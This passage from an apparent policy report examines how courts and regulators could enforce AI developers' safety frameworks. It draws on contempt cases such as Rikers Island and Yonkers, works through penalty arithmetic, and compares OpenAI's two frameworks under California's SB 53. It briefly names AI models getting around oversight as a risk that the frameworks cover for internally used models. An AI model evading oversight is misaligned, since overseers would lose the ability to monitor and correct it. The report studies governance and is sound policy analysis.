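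AB 1405 does not require audits, whereas Illinois will from 2028. Under AB 1405, the auditor gives its report to the client and does not have to publish it or send it to the state. The auditor must keep the report and the supporting evidence for ten years, so the attorney general might obtain them in a later investigation, but would first need a reason to investigate.

The client can also still choose and pay its auditor. Under AB 1405, reasonable pay for an audit is not in itself a conflict of interest, and the bill does not provide for random assignment of auditors or routine back-checks. This is the same basic arrangement that produced false reports in Gujarat, but with stricter rules on conflicts and a way to complain. The state can still add independence standards by regulation before 2029. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that she expects 2027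 to be "the year of the AI audit", and that she expects more rules from other states and possibly from Congress.

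## How are deadlines and penalties set?

A monitor's finding that a developer skipped a promised test has no consequences for the developer until a court or regulator imposes a penalty. If a judge has already ordered the test, the court imposes the penalty through contempt proceedings.

### What must a court find first?

Federal judges in New York apply a test that Swain (2024), in *Opinion and Order on Motion for Contempt*, used against New York City over violence in its Rikers Island jails. The side asking for contempt must show that:

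1. the order was clear and unambiguous
2. the proof of disobedience is clear and convincing, a higher standard than most civil cases require
3. the other side did not make diligent and reasonable attempts to comply.

It doesn't have to show that the disobedience was deliberate.

The third item largely overlaps with the defences in California's prison case, substantial compliance and impossibility, but there the state had to prove them. Who has the burden of proof could decide a close case. If a developer claims that it couldn't find enough qualified testers, it holds most of the evidence about its own hiring, so the enforcer would prefer the California rule. In New York a party need not try every possible means of complying, but Judge Laura Taylor Swain expected it to check whether its measures worked and to change them if they didn't.

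A party may also have honestly misread the order. The U.S. Supreme Court considered this in Taggart v. Lorenzen (2019). Bradley Taggart, part-owner of an Oregon company, went bankrupt while the company and its other owners were suing him. A bankruptcy court order released him from his earlier debts. The other side later won legal fees in the lawsuit, and the bankruptcy court held it in contempt for collecting them. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit ruled that a good-faith belief that the order didn't cover the fees was a complete defence, even if the belief was unreasonable.

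The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that rule and also rejected anything close to automatic liability. According to Justia's *Taggart v. Lorenzen* (2019), a court may find contempt if there is "no fair ground of doubt" that the order barred the conduct. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Taggart v. Lorenzen* (2019), a law firm summary, describes this as having "no objectively reasonable basis" for thinking the conduct lawful.

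If a judge's order had contained the disputed clause about safeguards in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, OpenAI would have needed a reading of the clause that a reasonable person could share to avoid contempt. Proving that it sincerely believed its own reading would not have been enough. A reasonable reading is easier to find when a clause is ambiguous.

### Why vague promises defeat contempt

In 2018 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out an FTC order against LabMD, a medical testing company, because of the order's wording. The FTC had found LabMD's data security inadequate and ordered it to set up a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect people's information. According to WilmerHale's *Eleventh Circuit Concludes FTC Data Security Order Unenforceable* (2018), the judges objected that the order didn't tell LabMD to stop any specific act and held the company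 to "an indeterminable standard of reasonableness".

The standard of proof made this worse, because the FTC needed clear and convincing evidence that a security practice was unreasonable. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2018), an advocacy group, the FTC could never have met that standard because the order gave no measure of what was reasonable.

Many promises in safety frameworks are too vague. If a judge copied OpenAI's promise to have "sufficiently minimized" risks into an order, the order would probably be unenforceable. An order to review every action in at least 99% of internal agent runs within an hour would be much more likely to be enforceable.

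However, an organisation can weaken its own objection to vague wording. The Rikers orders used inexact terms, telling the jails department to "minimize" unnecessary force by its emergency teams and to "reduce" its use of certain job assignments. Swain still found the orders clear, relying on the fact that the city had helped to draft them and had never asked for clarification. An agreed order may therefore be easier to enforce than the same words imposed by a judge.

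### Coercive, compensatory and punitive fines

The California prison fines counted as civil because the state could have avoided them by obeying in time. Lawyers call such fines *coercive*. A fine of $1 million for each day a developer is late installing a monitoring system would also be coercive. If unmonitored agents damage another company's servers and the judge makes the developer pay for the repairs, the payment is *compensatory*. A flat fine of $50 million for missing the deadline is *punitive* and requires criminal proceedings.

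The leading case, United Mine Workers v. Bagwell (1994), came from a coal strike in Virginia. A judge had banned violence and the blocking of roads. After finding 72 violations, he fined the union $642,000 and said he would fine it $100,000 for each future violent breach and $20,000 for each non-violent one. He later found more than 400 further violations and raised the total to over $64 million. These figures come from *Int'l Union, United Mine Workers of Am. v. Bagwell* on the study site PastPaperHero, which also reports that about $52 million was to go to the state and two counties instead of the coal companies.

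The trial judge called these fines coercive. Blackmun (1994), writing for the Supreme Court in *Mine Workers v. Bagwell*, held that they were criminal and required a jury trial, even though the judge had announced the amounts in advance.

This ruling limits how far enforcers can rely on the California prison case, where advance notice was one reason the court upheld the fines. The prison department could reduce next month's fine by hiring people, but the union had no similar way to reduce a fine for a road its members had already blocked. Daily fines therefore suit orders to do something, such as run a test, better than orders not to do something.

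According to the commentary in Chan Robles' *Constitution of the USA*, the Court also treated fines for breaking a complex injunction as requiring criminal procedure unless they compensate somebody, but it was vague about what counts as complex. If a judge copied a forty-page safety framework into an order, the organisation could argue that the order was complex and that any non-compensatory fine required criminal procedure. An enforcer would therefore do better to ask for a few specific acts, each with a deadline.

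### Milestones, automatic fines and extensions

If an order sets only a final deadline, the judge may not learn until that day that the organisation never started. Interim milestones reveal the problem earlier. For the monitoring system, an order could require a complete list of agent runs by day 30, coverage of half of them by day 60, and coverage of 99% by day 120. If the developer has no list on day 30, the judge can act 90 days before the final deadline.

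Milestones also need penalties for missing them. In August 2023 Judge Swain ordered New York's jails department to complete a set of urgent measures by the end of the year. The department did not substantially carry out the measures by any of the deadlines, and the order had no automatic fine. With an automatic fine, the judge sets the daily amount in the order, so the organisation knows beforehand what each day of delay will cost. It can still dispute whether it missed the deadline.

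Some delays are justified, so an order also needs a way to grant more time. An organisation should have to ask before the deadline, show what it has done, explain what prevented the rest and propose a new date. New York City did little of this. Swain, quoting an earlier judgment, found that the city had let deadlines pass "without advance announcements or volunteered explanations".

Officers at Rikers can bid for a particular post and then refuse to work anywhere else. The city had agreed to reduce this practice. Its jails commissioner suggested that the requirement "may warrant modification", but she did so in a statement opposing contempt. The city also defended a work schedule that its union contracts apparently required, yet the monitor found no sign that it had tried to renegotiate the schedule or get a waiver. A judge has much more reason to give extra time to an organisation that has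 asked for such changes and been refused.

### Yonkers and the doubling fine

Fines can work quickly when a single vote will end them. Judge Leonard Sand found in 1985 that Yonkers, just north of New York City, had deliberately segregated its housing. The city then failed to carry out large parts of his remedial order. In January 1988 its council voted five to two to approve a consent decree, in which the city promised to pass a law within 90 days. Among other things, the law would require developers of apartment buildings to subsidise at least 20% of the homes. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Spallone v. United States* (1990) describes what happened after the city missed that deadline.

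On 26 July Sand gave the council until 1 August to pass the law. If the council missed the deadline, the city would be fined $100 for the first day, and the fine would double each day after that. Council members in contempt would each pay $500 a day, and go to jail if the law had not passed by 10 August. The council voted the law down, four to three.

The city's fine on day *n* was $100 × 2ⁿ⁻¹, which looks harmless for about a week:

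| Day | Fine for that day | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $100 |
| 7 | $6,400 | $12,700 |
| 14 | $819,200 | $1,638,300 |
| 15 | $1,638,400 | $3,276,700 |
| 21 | $104,857,600 | $209,715,100 |

An appeals court briefly suspended the fines, then capped the city's fines at $1 million a day, a limit the formula would exceed on day 15. After two weeks of fines, the city's emergency budget required it to cut rubbish collection, close all its libraries and parks, and lay off about 447 people. The city expected to lay off another 1,100 over the next four weeks. On 9 September the council passed the law by five votes to two.

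The amount Yonkers paid is less certain. The city and the four councillors paid $833,200 between them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Yonkers Asks High Court to Void Contempt Fines*. The councillors paid $3,500 each, which leaves $819,200 for the city. That equals the fine for day 14 alone and is half of what the formula gives for the whole two weeks.

The four councillors challenged their own fines in the Supreme Court and won five to four. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that a court must use the "least possible power adequate to the end proposed", and that Sand should have fined only the city at first. The councillors had never been parties to the lawsuit, and Sand had good reason to expect that fining the city would work. Eight months earlier, the threat of bankrupting fines against the city alone had made the council give way on a related housing plan within a day.

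Rehnquist also objected to personal fines on democratic grounds. A councillor who votes for a law to save the city from bankruptcy is still weighing the city's interests, as legislators regularly do, whereas one who votes for it to avoid a personal fine is thinking about his own money. The Court allowed a judge to consider personal fines only if fines on the city fail to bring compliance within a reasonable time.

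Justice William Brennan replied for the dissenters that the councillors' defiance had caused the deadlock, and that Sand, who had dealt with them for years, knew better what would make them comply. The majority was right that the city's fines were enough, but because of the delay, residents lost their libraries and hundreds of city workers lost their jobs, while the councillors' fines had stopped after a week.

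### Rikers Island, where fines would not have worked

New York City's jails show the opposite problem, since no single vote could make them safe. Prisoners sued in 2012 over excessive force by staff, in the sixth such class action against the city. The court then moved through the following steps, recorded in its 2024 contempt opinion and by Swain (2025), in *Opinion and Order Regarding Appointment of a Nunez Remediation Manager*:

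| Date | What the court did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | Entered a consent judgment with hundreds of provisions and a monitor | The monitor's first nine reports found repeated breaches |
| August 2020 | Entered a first remedial order | Key breaches continued a year later |
| September and November 2021 | Entered two more remedial orders | The monitor called many requirements "simply unattainable" until the department fixed basic failures |
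| June 2022 | Entered an Action Plan with four priorities | The monitor found no substantial progress by July 2023 |
| November 2024 | Held the city in contempt of 18 provisions | The two sides submitted competing proposals for a remedy |
| May 2025 | Decided to appoint an outside manager | The manager took office in January 2026 |

The city agreed to every order in the table up to the Action Plan, and helped write that plan in at least 15 meetings. In March 2023 Swain refused an earlier request for contempt, over a rule on tracking how long new arrivals wait for a place, because the department had by then taken "substantial steps" to fix its system. The plan as a whole was less successful. Staff used force at an average monthly rate of 3.96 incidents per 100 people in custody in 2016 and 9.33 in 2023.

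The city objected that these years were not comparable, because it had changed its definition of force, installed more cameras and held a different population. Those are fair reasons to be cautious about the trend, but Swain answered that none of them explained why the city had not carried out the measures it had agreed to.

The city also could not claim a shortage of staff, as California had. For most of the period it employed more officers than it had people in custody, but still left posts uncovered. It moved some officers from four days on and two off to five days on and two off, which should have put more people on duty. But it then gave those officers 18 extra days off a year, so the change filled no additional posts.

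Swain considered fines and rejected them. The city already paid large sums to people injured in its jails, including $37.2 million in claims against the department in the 2022 financial year, and this had not changed its behaviour. Taxpayers would pay any fines. She also thought jailing officials would do little to advance reform. Yonkers could obey by passing one law, whereas New York had to change how thousands of officers worked each day, and its leaders had shown little ability to do that.

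She therefore transferred some of their powers to a *remediation manager* who reports directly to her. The manager's powers resemble a receiver's, but he can't freely cancel union contracts, according to Law360. The city wanted its own commissioner to do the job, but Swain had already found that the commissioner was not independent enough and refused to reconsider, Queens Daily Eagle's *Federal judge refuses city’s request to review Rikers receivership order* (2025) reported.

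Nicholas Deml, a former head of Vermont's prisons, became the manager in January 2026. A new mayor and a reform-minded commissioner had also taken office, and the monitor noted a "positive shift" in the city's approach. But in September the monitor accused the department of trying to "evade transparency and impede cooperation and collaboration" (Kost, 2026, *NYC jail reform seemed on track*). In the Nunez Independent Monitor's *Status Report* (2026), filed at the end of that month, he wrote that the constitutional violations persisted and in some cases might have worsened. In his account of three recent deaths, he described officers abandoning their posts. In early December he still warned of an "ongoing risk of harm" (Lau, 2026, *An ‘ongoing risk of harm’ on Rikers Island persists, says federal monitor*).

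These reports show that a court can replace the person in charge much faster than it can change the institution. They don't show that the new arrangement has failed, because Deml has been in charge for less than a year.

### When is a penalty large enough?

A penalty gives an organisation a financial reason to comply only if

*p × F > C*

where *p* is the probability that it will have to pay, *F* is the size of the penalty, and *C* is what it saves by not complying.

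Suppose a developer has $40 billion in yearly revenue, and running its promised tests would delay a new model by a week and cost it $50 million in profit (an invented figure). Suppose also that outsiders discover half of the cases where a developer skips its tests, that an enforcer sues in half of those cases, and that it wins 80% of its suits. The probability of a penalty, *p*, is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 20%, so the penalty has to exceed $50 million ÷ 0.2 = $250 million to make skipping the tests unprofitable on average.

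| Law | Maximum penalty | Expected penalty at *p* = 20% | Value of *p* needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | $200,000 | None is high enough |
| California's Unfair Competition Law, one violation | $2,500 | $500 | None is high enough |
| EU AI Act, 3% of turnover | $1.2 billion | $240 million | About 4.2% |

The Californian penalties would deter this developer only if a court counted more than 250 violations under SB 53, each at the maximum, or more than 100,000 under the Unfair Competition Law. The European figure is also a maximum, and the Commission could impose a much smaller fine. But the European maximum is a percentage of turnover, so it grows with the company, while SB 53's is a fixed dollar amount.

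Raising *p* can deter as much as raising *F*. If a monitor made discovery certain and the other two figures stayed the same, *p* would double to 40% and the necessary penalty would fall to $125 million. Vague wording lowers *p* because it makes the enforcer less likely to win.

The calculation changes once a developer is under a court order with daily fines. The court is already watching, so *p* may be close to 1, and the fine only has to exceed what the developer saves each day, about $7.1 million in this example. In the California prison case, the judge tried to work out such a figure from the salaries the state was saving. A fine that doubles daily makes this estimate unnecessary, because it would eventually exceed the developer's savings, whatever they are. Starting from $100, it would pass $7.1 million on day 18, unless an appeals court capped it first.

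### Halting, licences and publicity

A company can pay a small fine and carry on, but an order to stop prevents that. If one model brings in a quarter of the developer's $40 billion annual revenue, taking it off the market for two weeks would cost the developer about $380 million. The order would also keep the hazard off the market during the litigation. Judges may hesitate to issue one, though, if hospitals or other businesses rely on the model. An order covering only sales also wouldn't address dangers that arise before release, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

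When an organisation needs a licence to operate, a regulator can stop it by withdrawing the licence, without first winning a lawsuit. A North Sea operator can't run its platform without an accepted safety case, but SB 53 doesn't require developers to hold a licence, so California has none to withdraw. A threat to shut an organisation down is also hard to believe when the public can't do without its service. New York can't simply shut its jails, for example. *New York City unveils a bold plan to move its jails* (NPR, 2026) describes the plan to close Rikers that the city published in November 2026, but the city first needs somewhere else to hold people.

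Publicity costs an enforcer almost nothing and doesn't depend on a judge, but by itself it has worked poorly in these cases. The Rikers monitor had filed more than 50 public reports by the time of the 2024 contempt finding, and violence was worse than when he started. In Yonkers, many white voters opposed the housing plan, so bad publicity elsewhere gave councillors little reason to support it. An AI developer may be more sensitive to publicity because its business customers can move to a competitor, but they will do so only if they learn which promise it broke and care more about that than about having the best model.

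## Does legal enforcement lead organisations to write weaker plans?

A penalty for breaking a written promise also gives an organisation a reason to promise less. If a state can fine a developer for skipping tests in its safety framework, the developer can avoid fines by testing more reliably or by promising fewer tests, and promising fewer tests is cheaper. Coglianese and Lazer's model similarly implied that firms may leave out findings that are expensive to act on if they expect a regulator to enforce them.

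A cautious company can weaken its plan by deleting a promise, changing "will" to "may", or adding "as appropriate". It can also keep the ambitious text in a separate document that the law doesn't cover. This last method is the hardest to notice, because the promise stays on the company's website.

SB 53's fines alone are too small to give a large developer much reason either to weaken its safety plan or to keep the promises in it. Suppose a developer sees a 20% chance that it will someday release a model without an outside test it promised, and a 20% chance of having to pay if it does. At $1 million for one violation, the promise costs it 0.2 × 0.2 × $1 million = $40,000 on average, which is negligible for a company with $40 billion in revenue.

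The investigation and headlines that follow a breach could harm a company far more than the fine. The people who draft the plan may also be more cautious than the company as a whole, since a lawyer gets blamed for a breach but gets little credit for ambitious wording.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI is a good test because it has published two plans. The Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025, and that version was still in use in late October 2026, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). The newer plan, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, came out in May 2026. OpenAI wrote it to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice, and names it as its official framework under SB 53. The company's legal department oversees updates to it.

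Not For Private Gain calls the newer document a "watered-down version" of the older one and bases this on four differences. The two texts compare as follows:

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping development | If a model reaches Critical capability, "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No halt rule; OpenAI will not release a model if the remaining risk is too high |
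| Outside testing | If a release warrants it, and "when available and feasible, OpenAI will work with third-parties" | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input from external experts" |
| Who decides | The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, approves threat models and judges whether safeguards are sufficient; top management has the final say | The group's recommendations inform OpenAI's reasons for accepting a risk |
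| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covers "significant agents deployed only internally" if they are a big step up in capability | Covers internal models "in some cases", for risks from getting around oversight |

The halt rule is the most important loss. Both documents define the top level of cyber capability in nearly the same words, but only the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to stop when a model reaches it. Under the newer document, a model "may be approved for continued development and internal use" if the remaining risk is acceptable. This implies that OpenAI would withhold approval if the risk were unacceptable, but an enforcer would have to persuade a judge to read that duty into the text.

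The older promise is also weaker than it sounds. The halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, which the framework leaves for later, and OpenAI decides what that standard is.

On 7 August, OpenAI decided that its model Astra might have Critical cyber capability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company required its strictest security controls for work on the model, continued the training and tests that met them, and kept many others paused. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that the model was Critical. The halt rule doesn't specify where OpenAI has to set out the missing safeguards standard. OpenAI can say that it kept its promise if the August controls count as that standard, but not if the standard had to appear in the Preparedness Framework first,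 because the company hadn't updated that document.

The coalition overstates the difference between the two documents on outside testing, because OpenAI could release a model without any outside test under either one. Under the newer document, OpenAI "may" work with third parties. The older one commits it to doing so, but only if OpenAI decides that a release warrants outside testing and suitable testers are available.

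For internal decisions, the newer document refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI also writes there that the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices". California's attorney general could use both passages to argue that the stricter promises are part of OpenAI's legal framework. OpenAI would reply that it named only one document as its framework under SB 53.

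The gap on internal models seems more serious after the attack on Hugging Face. SB 53 covers risks from internal use, and OpenAI's "in some cases" is too vague because it doesn't specify which cases.

### Did the law cause the difference?

The legal document is stronger than the Preparedness Framework in some respects. The framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The legal document sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, close to SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. It also covers harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections. In 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks it tracks under the framework. SB 53's definition doesn't include manipulation, so the European rules are probably why OpenAI brought it back.

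OpenAI therefore added subjects the law names and left out a halt rule that SB 53 doesn't mention. Some of the additions are shallow. For example, OpenAI sets no risk levels for manipulation and calls its approach "exploratory".

OpenAI seems to have divided its commitments between documents more than it has weakened them. When OpenAI (2026) announced the new document, it called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach and acknowledged that some of its internal practices go beyond what the law requires. It kept the older promises but made them harder to enforce under SB 53. Anthropic also has a separate document for legal compliance.

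Developers also weakened their plans before SB 53 existed. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported the change on manipulation five months before Governor Newsom signed the law. Competition can produce the same result without any penalties. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI reserves the right to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. It may do so only if:

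- this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk
- it publicly acknowledges the change
- its safeguards stay more protective than the rival's.

These conditions are sensible for one company, but if every developer had the same clause, the least careful one could lead the others to lower their standards towards its own.

A developer can still be sued for breaking a promise that it left out of the legal document. California's lawsuit uses OpenAI's alleged failures to follow its own policies as evidence of deception, so developers could become more cautious in everything they publish, not only in their frameworks. So far, OpenAI is still making specific claims. Two days after California sued over its claims about monitoring, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which states that it now monitors "all internal deployments that use tools". A single unmonitored deployment would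 disprove this. The same post is vaguer about who decides, saying only that OpenAI's safety determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group.

### How strong were the plans to begin with?

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers in December 2025, the month before SB 53 took effect. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. For each developer on each criterion, they recorded a score, supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

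The scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that copied the best-scoring company's practices on each criterion would have scored 54%.

Some of the gaps would make a framework very hard to enforce:

- All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with nothing to measure.
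- Most scored close to zero on looking for risks that nobody had yet identified.
- For loss of control, companies typically described research they hoped to do instead of safeguards they would apply.
- Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero.

Most companies also used phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as important as pausing development. Developers wrote this wording before SB 53 took effect, so the law's penalties can't have caused it, although some developers may have expected regulation. The study also found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification.

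These scores measure what companies wrote, and a company may do more or less than it writes. The method also gives credit for including a commitment, regardless of its quality, and the scoring involves judgement. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark is demanding for a young field. Even so, the results suggest that companies' plans contained few strong commitments that SB 53 could have led them to weaken.

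Scoring the 2026 documents on the same criteria would be a much better test than comparing two plans from one company. If scores fell only for developers that SB 53 covers, that would be evidence that enforcement weakens plans. If they fell for other developers too, competition would be a more likely cause.

### When a narrower promise is better

A narrower promise can be more useful to an enforcer if it is specific. The broad promise to "sufficiently minimize" risks is hard to enforce, but in August 2026 OpenAI described a monitoring system in far more detail. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after the system detects worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a highest-priority alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Someone monitoring compliance could check these times against a log. But OpenAI put them in a blog post and hedged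 them with "aim to" and "expected to".

A regulator may even prefer modest promises, as Britain's offshore regulator does when it asks operators for realistic limits.

Plans also have to change as developers learn. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the internal work it considered most dangerous and left some training and tests with tools unmonitored. It expanded the coverage afterwards. A binding plan would not have prevented the expansion, since a company can always do more than it promised. But a binding plan can become a problem when new safeguards compete with old ones for money, staff or computing power. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers. If the law also made the company keep running an obsolete system, the company would have fewer resources for the better one.

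Candour is harder to protect. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, some of the best evidence against OpenAI came from its own system card. If those admissions could have led to a fine of hundreds of millions of dollars, the company's lawyers would probably have cut them.

This complicates the earlier calculation of how large a penalty must be. Raising *F*, the fine, can lower *p*, the chance that the company has to pay it, because the company has more to gain from hiding its failures. If the fine doubles from $250 million to $500 million but *p* falls from 20% to 10%, the expected penalty is still $50 million, and the public learns less about the company's failures. One solution is to punish concealment more heavily than the breach itself and reduce the fine for a company that promptly reports its own failure.

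None of this shows that strong voluntary promises are better than weak binding ones. Rost compared six ways of governing AI and describes developers' voluntary commitments as the weakest institutional design of the six. A developer can also make both kinds of promise, as OpenAI does. The public is worse off if it relies on the stronger promises without realising that the weaker ones are easier to enforce.

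### What could stop plans from getting weaker?

Lawmakers have several possible remedies, and the existing rules contain only some of them.

| Remedy | SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum content | Ten subjects, but no minimum level of protection | Specified risk-management criteria for signatories of the Code |
| Approval by a regulator | No | No approval in advance, but the Commission can require stronger measures |
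| Reasons for changes | Yes, within 30 days of a material change | Yes, in a changelog |
| Ban on weakening the plan | No | No express ban |
| Comparison with peers | Developers describe how they use industry best practices | Frameworks have to be "state-of-the-art" |

Requiring minimum content already seems to work to some extent, since OpenAI's legal document covers manipulation. California could go further and require each developer to specify which capabilities would make it stop development and under what conditions it would resume. A template would make this requirement easier to meet. METR (2025) published a sample framework based mainly on the Code's safety and security chapter and released it into the public domain. However, companies might copy the template's headings and leave the substance vague.

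A minimum requirement works best when breaking it is an offence in itself. The tree-clearance laws set such a requirement for PG&E, and the AI Act's duties do so for developers in Europe.

If a regulator had to approve each framework, it could send back one that lacked a halt rule. The main difficulty is speed. OpenAI designated its first Critical model in September 2026, and in October it released another model at that level, GPT-6.1 Terra, to its paying users. Britain's offshore regulator normally needs six months for a new platform, and a regulator that took that long for each model couldn't keep up. It could instead approve the framework rather than every model, and review it again only when it changed. It would still need experts who could recognise a weak plan.

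Requiring reasons for every change is a small burden. Without them, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adaptation from a weakening of the plan, as Stelling and colleagues argue. But the rule may not apply if a company starts a new, narrower document instead of amending the old one.

OpenAI may have been in this position in May 2026. If the Preparedness Framework was its legal framework until then, as critics assumed in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, replacing it was arguably a material change that required a justification. OpenAI said in its announcement that the new document focuses on "specific regulatory obligations", but gave no reason for leaving out the halt rule. A better law would require a developer to list every safety commitment it leaves out of its legal framework and explain each omission.

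A ban on weakening plans would prevent this kind of retreat. The Clean Air Act has a limited ban, which protects air-quality standards. AI has no comparable standard, so an outright ban would have to protect the wording of the plan, including any mistakes. It would also discourage developers from making ambitious promises, because they could never withdraw them.

A waiting period would do less damage. A developer could weaken a promise after, say, 90 days' public notice, and the old promise would still apply to any model it released in the meantime. This would let the developer correct its mistakes without letting it delete a test the week before a release. An emergency exception could let it drop a safeguard immediately if the safeguard turned out to be dangerous, much as British offshore law excuses operators who depart from an unsafe procedure.

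Regulators could also require each developer to adopt any safeguard that a rival already uses or explain why it hasn't. A developer with the median score of 18% could reach 54% by adopting the best practices from across the industry. Regulators should compare developers with the best practice so far rather than the average, because companies could all lower an average together. But even the combined best practices scored only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk, so a developer could match all of its rivals on that part of the plan and still do it poorly.

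Common rules would also put careful developers at less of a disadvantage. OpenAI writes in *People must remain in control of the future* that pausing its most capable models in September came "at a real competitive cost", and calls for shared standards so that cautious developers don't fall behind. OpenAI has an obvious interest in slowing its rivals when it slows itself, but the argument is sound. A developer has less reason to remove a halt rule from its plan if its competitors must have one too.

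## How does enforcement against a public body differ from enforcement against a private developer?

An AI developer that slows down to improve safety can lose business to a rival, a risk that a prison department doesn't face. This is one of several differences that affect how far experience with prisons, schools and police forces applies to AI.

| | Public body | Private AI developer |
|---|---|---|
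| Source of the duty | The Constitution or a statute; the plan is a way of obeying it | Under SB 53, largely the developer's own framework |
| Who may sue | Often the people affected, sometimes another government | Usually only a public official |
| Who bears a fine | Taxpayers | The owners, and customers if the company can raise its prices |
| Stopping or moving | The service usually has to continue where it is | A court can halt a product; the company can move some work or leave a market |
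| Secrecy | Records are often public, except for reasons such as privacy and security | Trade secrets, security and free-speech objections |
| Rewriting the plan | Needs a judge's approval once a court order has adopted the plan | The developer can revise its framework, but not a court order |
| Change of government | New officials inherit court orders, but a government that sued may drop its case | A new enforcer may lose interest in the company |

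### The law behind the plan

A public body's plan usually serves a legal duty that predates the plan. In 1992 English learners in Nogales, Arizona, and their parents sued the state under a federal law that requires "appropriate action" to overcome language barriers in schools. In 2000 a federal judge found that Arizona's extra funding for these students bore no relation to the cost of teaching them. The state missed later deadlines, and the judge imposed fines that rose from $500,000 to $2 million a day. The fines had passed $20 million by March 2006, when the legislature passed a law increasing the funding. The judge thought the new law was still inadequate. An appeals court cancelled the fines but later agreed with him that Arizona still had to comply with the original order.

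The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision by five votes to four in *Horne v. Flores* (2009). Justice Samuel Alito wrote that the lower courts had asked whether Arizona had fixed the funding gap, when they should have asked whether it was still breaking federal law. Since 2000, Nogales had reduced class sizes, improved teacher quality and adopted a different method of teaching English. These changes might have been enough to comply with the law without the extra money, because funding "is simply a means, not the end". The Court sent the case back for the lower courts to decide whether they were.

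A public body can ask a court to release it from a plan by showing that it now obeys the law in another way. A developer has no such argument under SB 53. If it promises an outside test and runs a better internal one instead, it has still departed from its framework. The European AI Act is closer to the Arizona case because its basic duty doesn't depend on the developer's framework.

### The democratic objection

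Alito also worried about who was governing Arizona's schools. Voters elect officials to divide a limited budget, and when a judge orders more money for one programme, others may lose funding. The judge had given the legislature 15 days to comply, although it was not then a party to the case.

Some of the officials who were parties did not seem to mind losing. The state never appealed the 2000 ruling, and the governor, the attorney general and the state board of education opposed efforts to end the court's supervision. Alito quoted Ross Sandler and David Schoenbrod's book *Democracy by Decree* (2003), which says that officials in such cases "frequently win by losing". An official who can't persuade the legislature to pay for a programme can agree to a court order that requires it. The next official is then bound by the order, even if voters elected her to do something else.

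Defenders of these orders can reply that elected legislators wrote the laws being enforced, and that constitutional rights are meant to protect people whom the majority might neglect. They can add that the court acts only because the public body has broken the law, and that it leaves the choice of methods to officials by adopting the body's own plan. This reply is strong in the California prison case, where a court found a violation after a trial and the state helped write the remedy. It is weaker when officials settle before any court has found a violation, or promise more than the law requires.

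Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the four dissenters in *Horne*, did not think the judge's orders had micromanaged the schools. Whichever side was right, little of the objection applies to AI developers, because the public didn't elect their managers. But a judge who writes detailed monitoring rules for one company may still be making policy for a whole industry, which is normally a legislature's job.

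### Can a state ignore a plan that it signed?

States have another defence that companies lack. The Eleventh Amendment to the US Constitution generally prevents individuals from suing a state in federal court without its consent. A 1908 case, *Ex parte Young*, lets them sue state officials instead, but only for an order about future conduct, not for compensation for past harm.

Texas officials tried to extend this protection to a plan they had agreed to. In 1993 mothers of children on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for poor people, sued over inadequate check-ups and other services. The officials settled in 1996 with a consent decree of about 80 pages that covered more than a million children. The decree was much more specific than the federal statute, which required Texas to provide or arrange screening when families requested it. For example, the decree required free telephone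 lines whose staff would give callers the details of a suitable doctor and help them arrange transport.

Two years later the mothers complained that Texas was not complying. The officials replied that a federal court could enforce the decree only if violating it also violated the statute. An appeals court agreed, but the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the argument in *Frew v. Hawkins* (2004). The decree had resolved a dispute about federal law and served that law's aims, so the court could enforce details the statute didn't mention, such as telephone lines. Judges can do more than approve a decree and then be left "hoping for compliance". The justices also relied on an earlier prison case that allowed financial penalties against a state agency that disobeyed a court.

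The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that such decrees could limit what future officials can do. It said that officials who want a decree changed should ask the judge, and must obey it until the judge changes or ends it. The judge should return control to the state promptly once the decree has achieved its purpose.

An AI developer has no such immunity, so a court can order it to pay for past harm as well as to change its conduct. California can therefore ask for OpenAI's past profits, a remedy that the prisoners and the Texas mothers could not have obtained from a state in federal court.

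### Changing a plan that has become a court order

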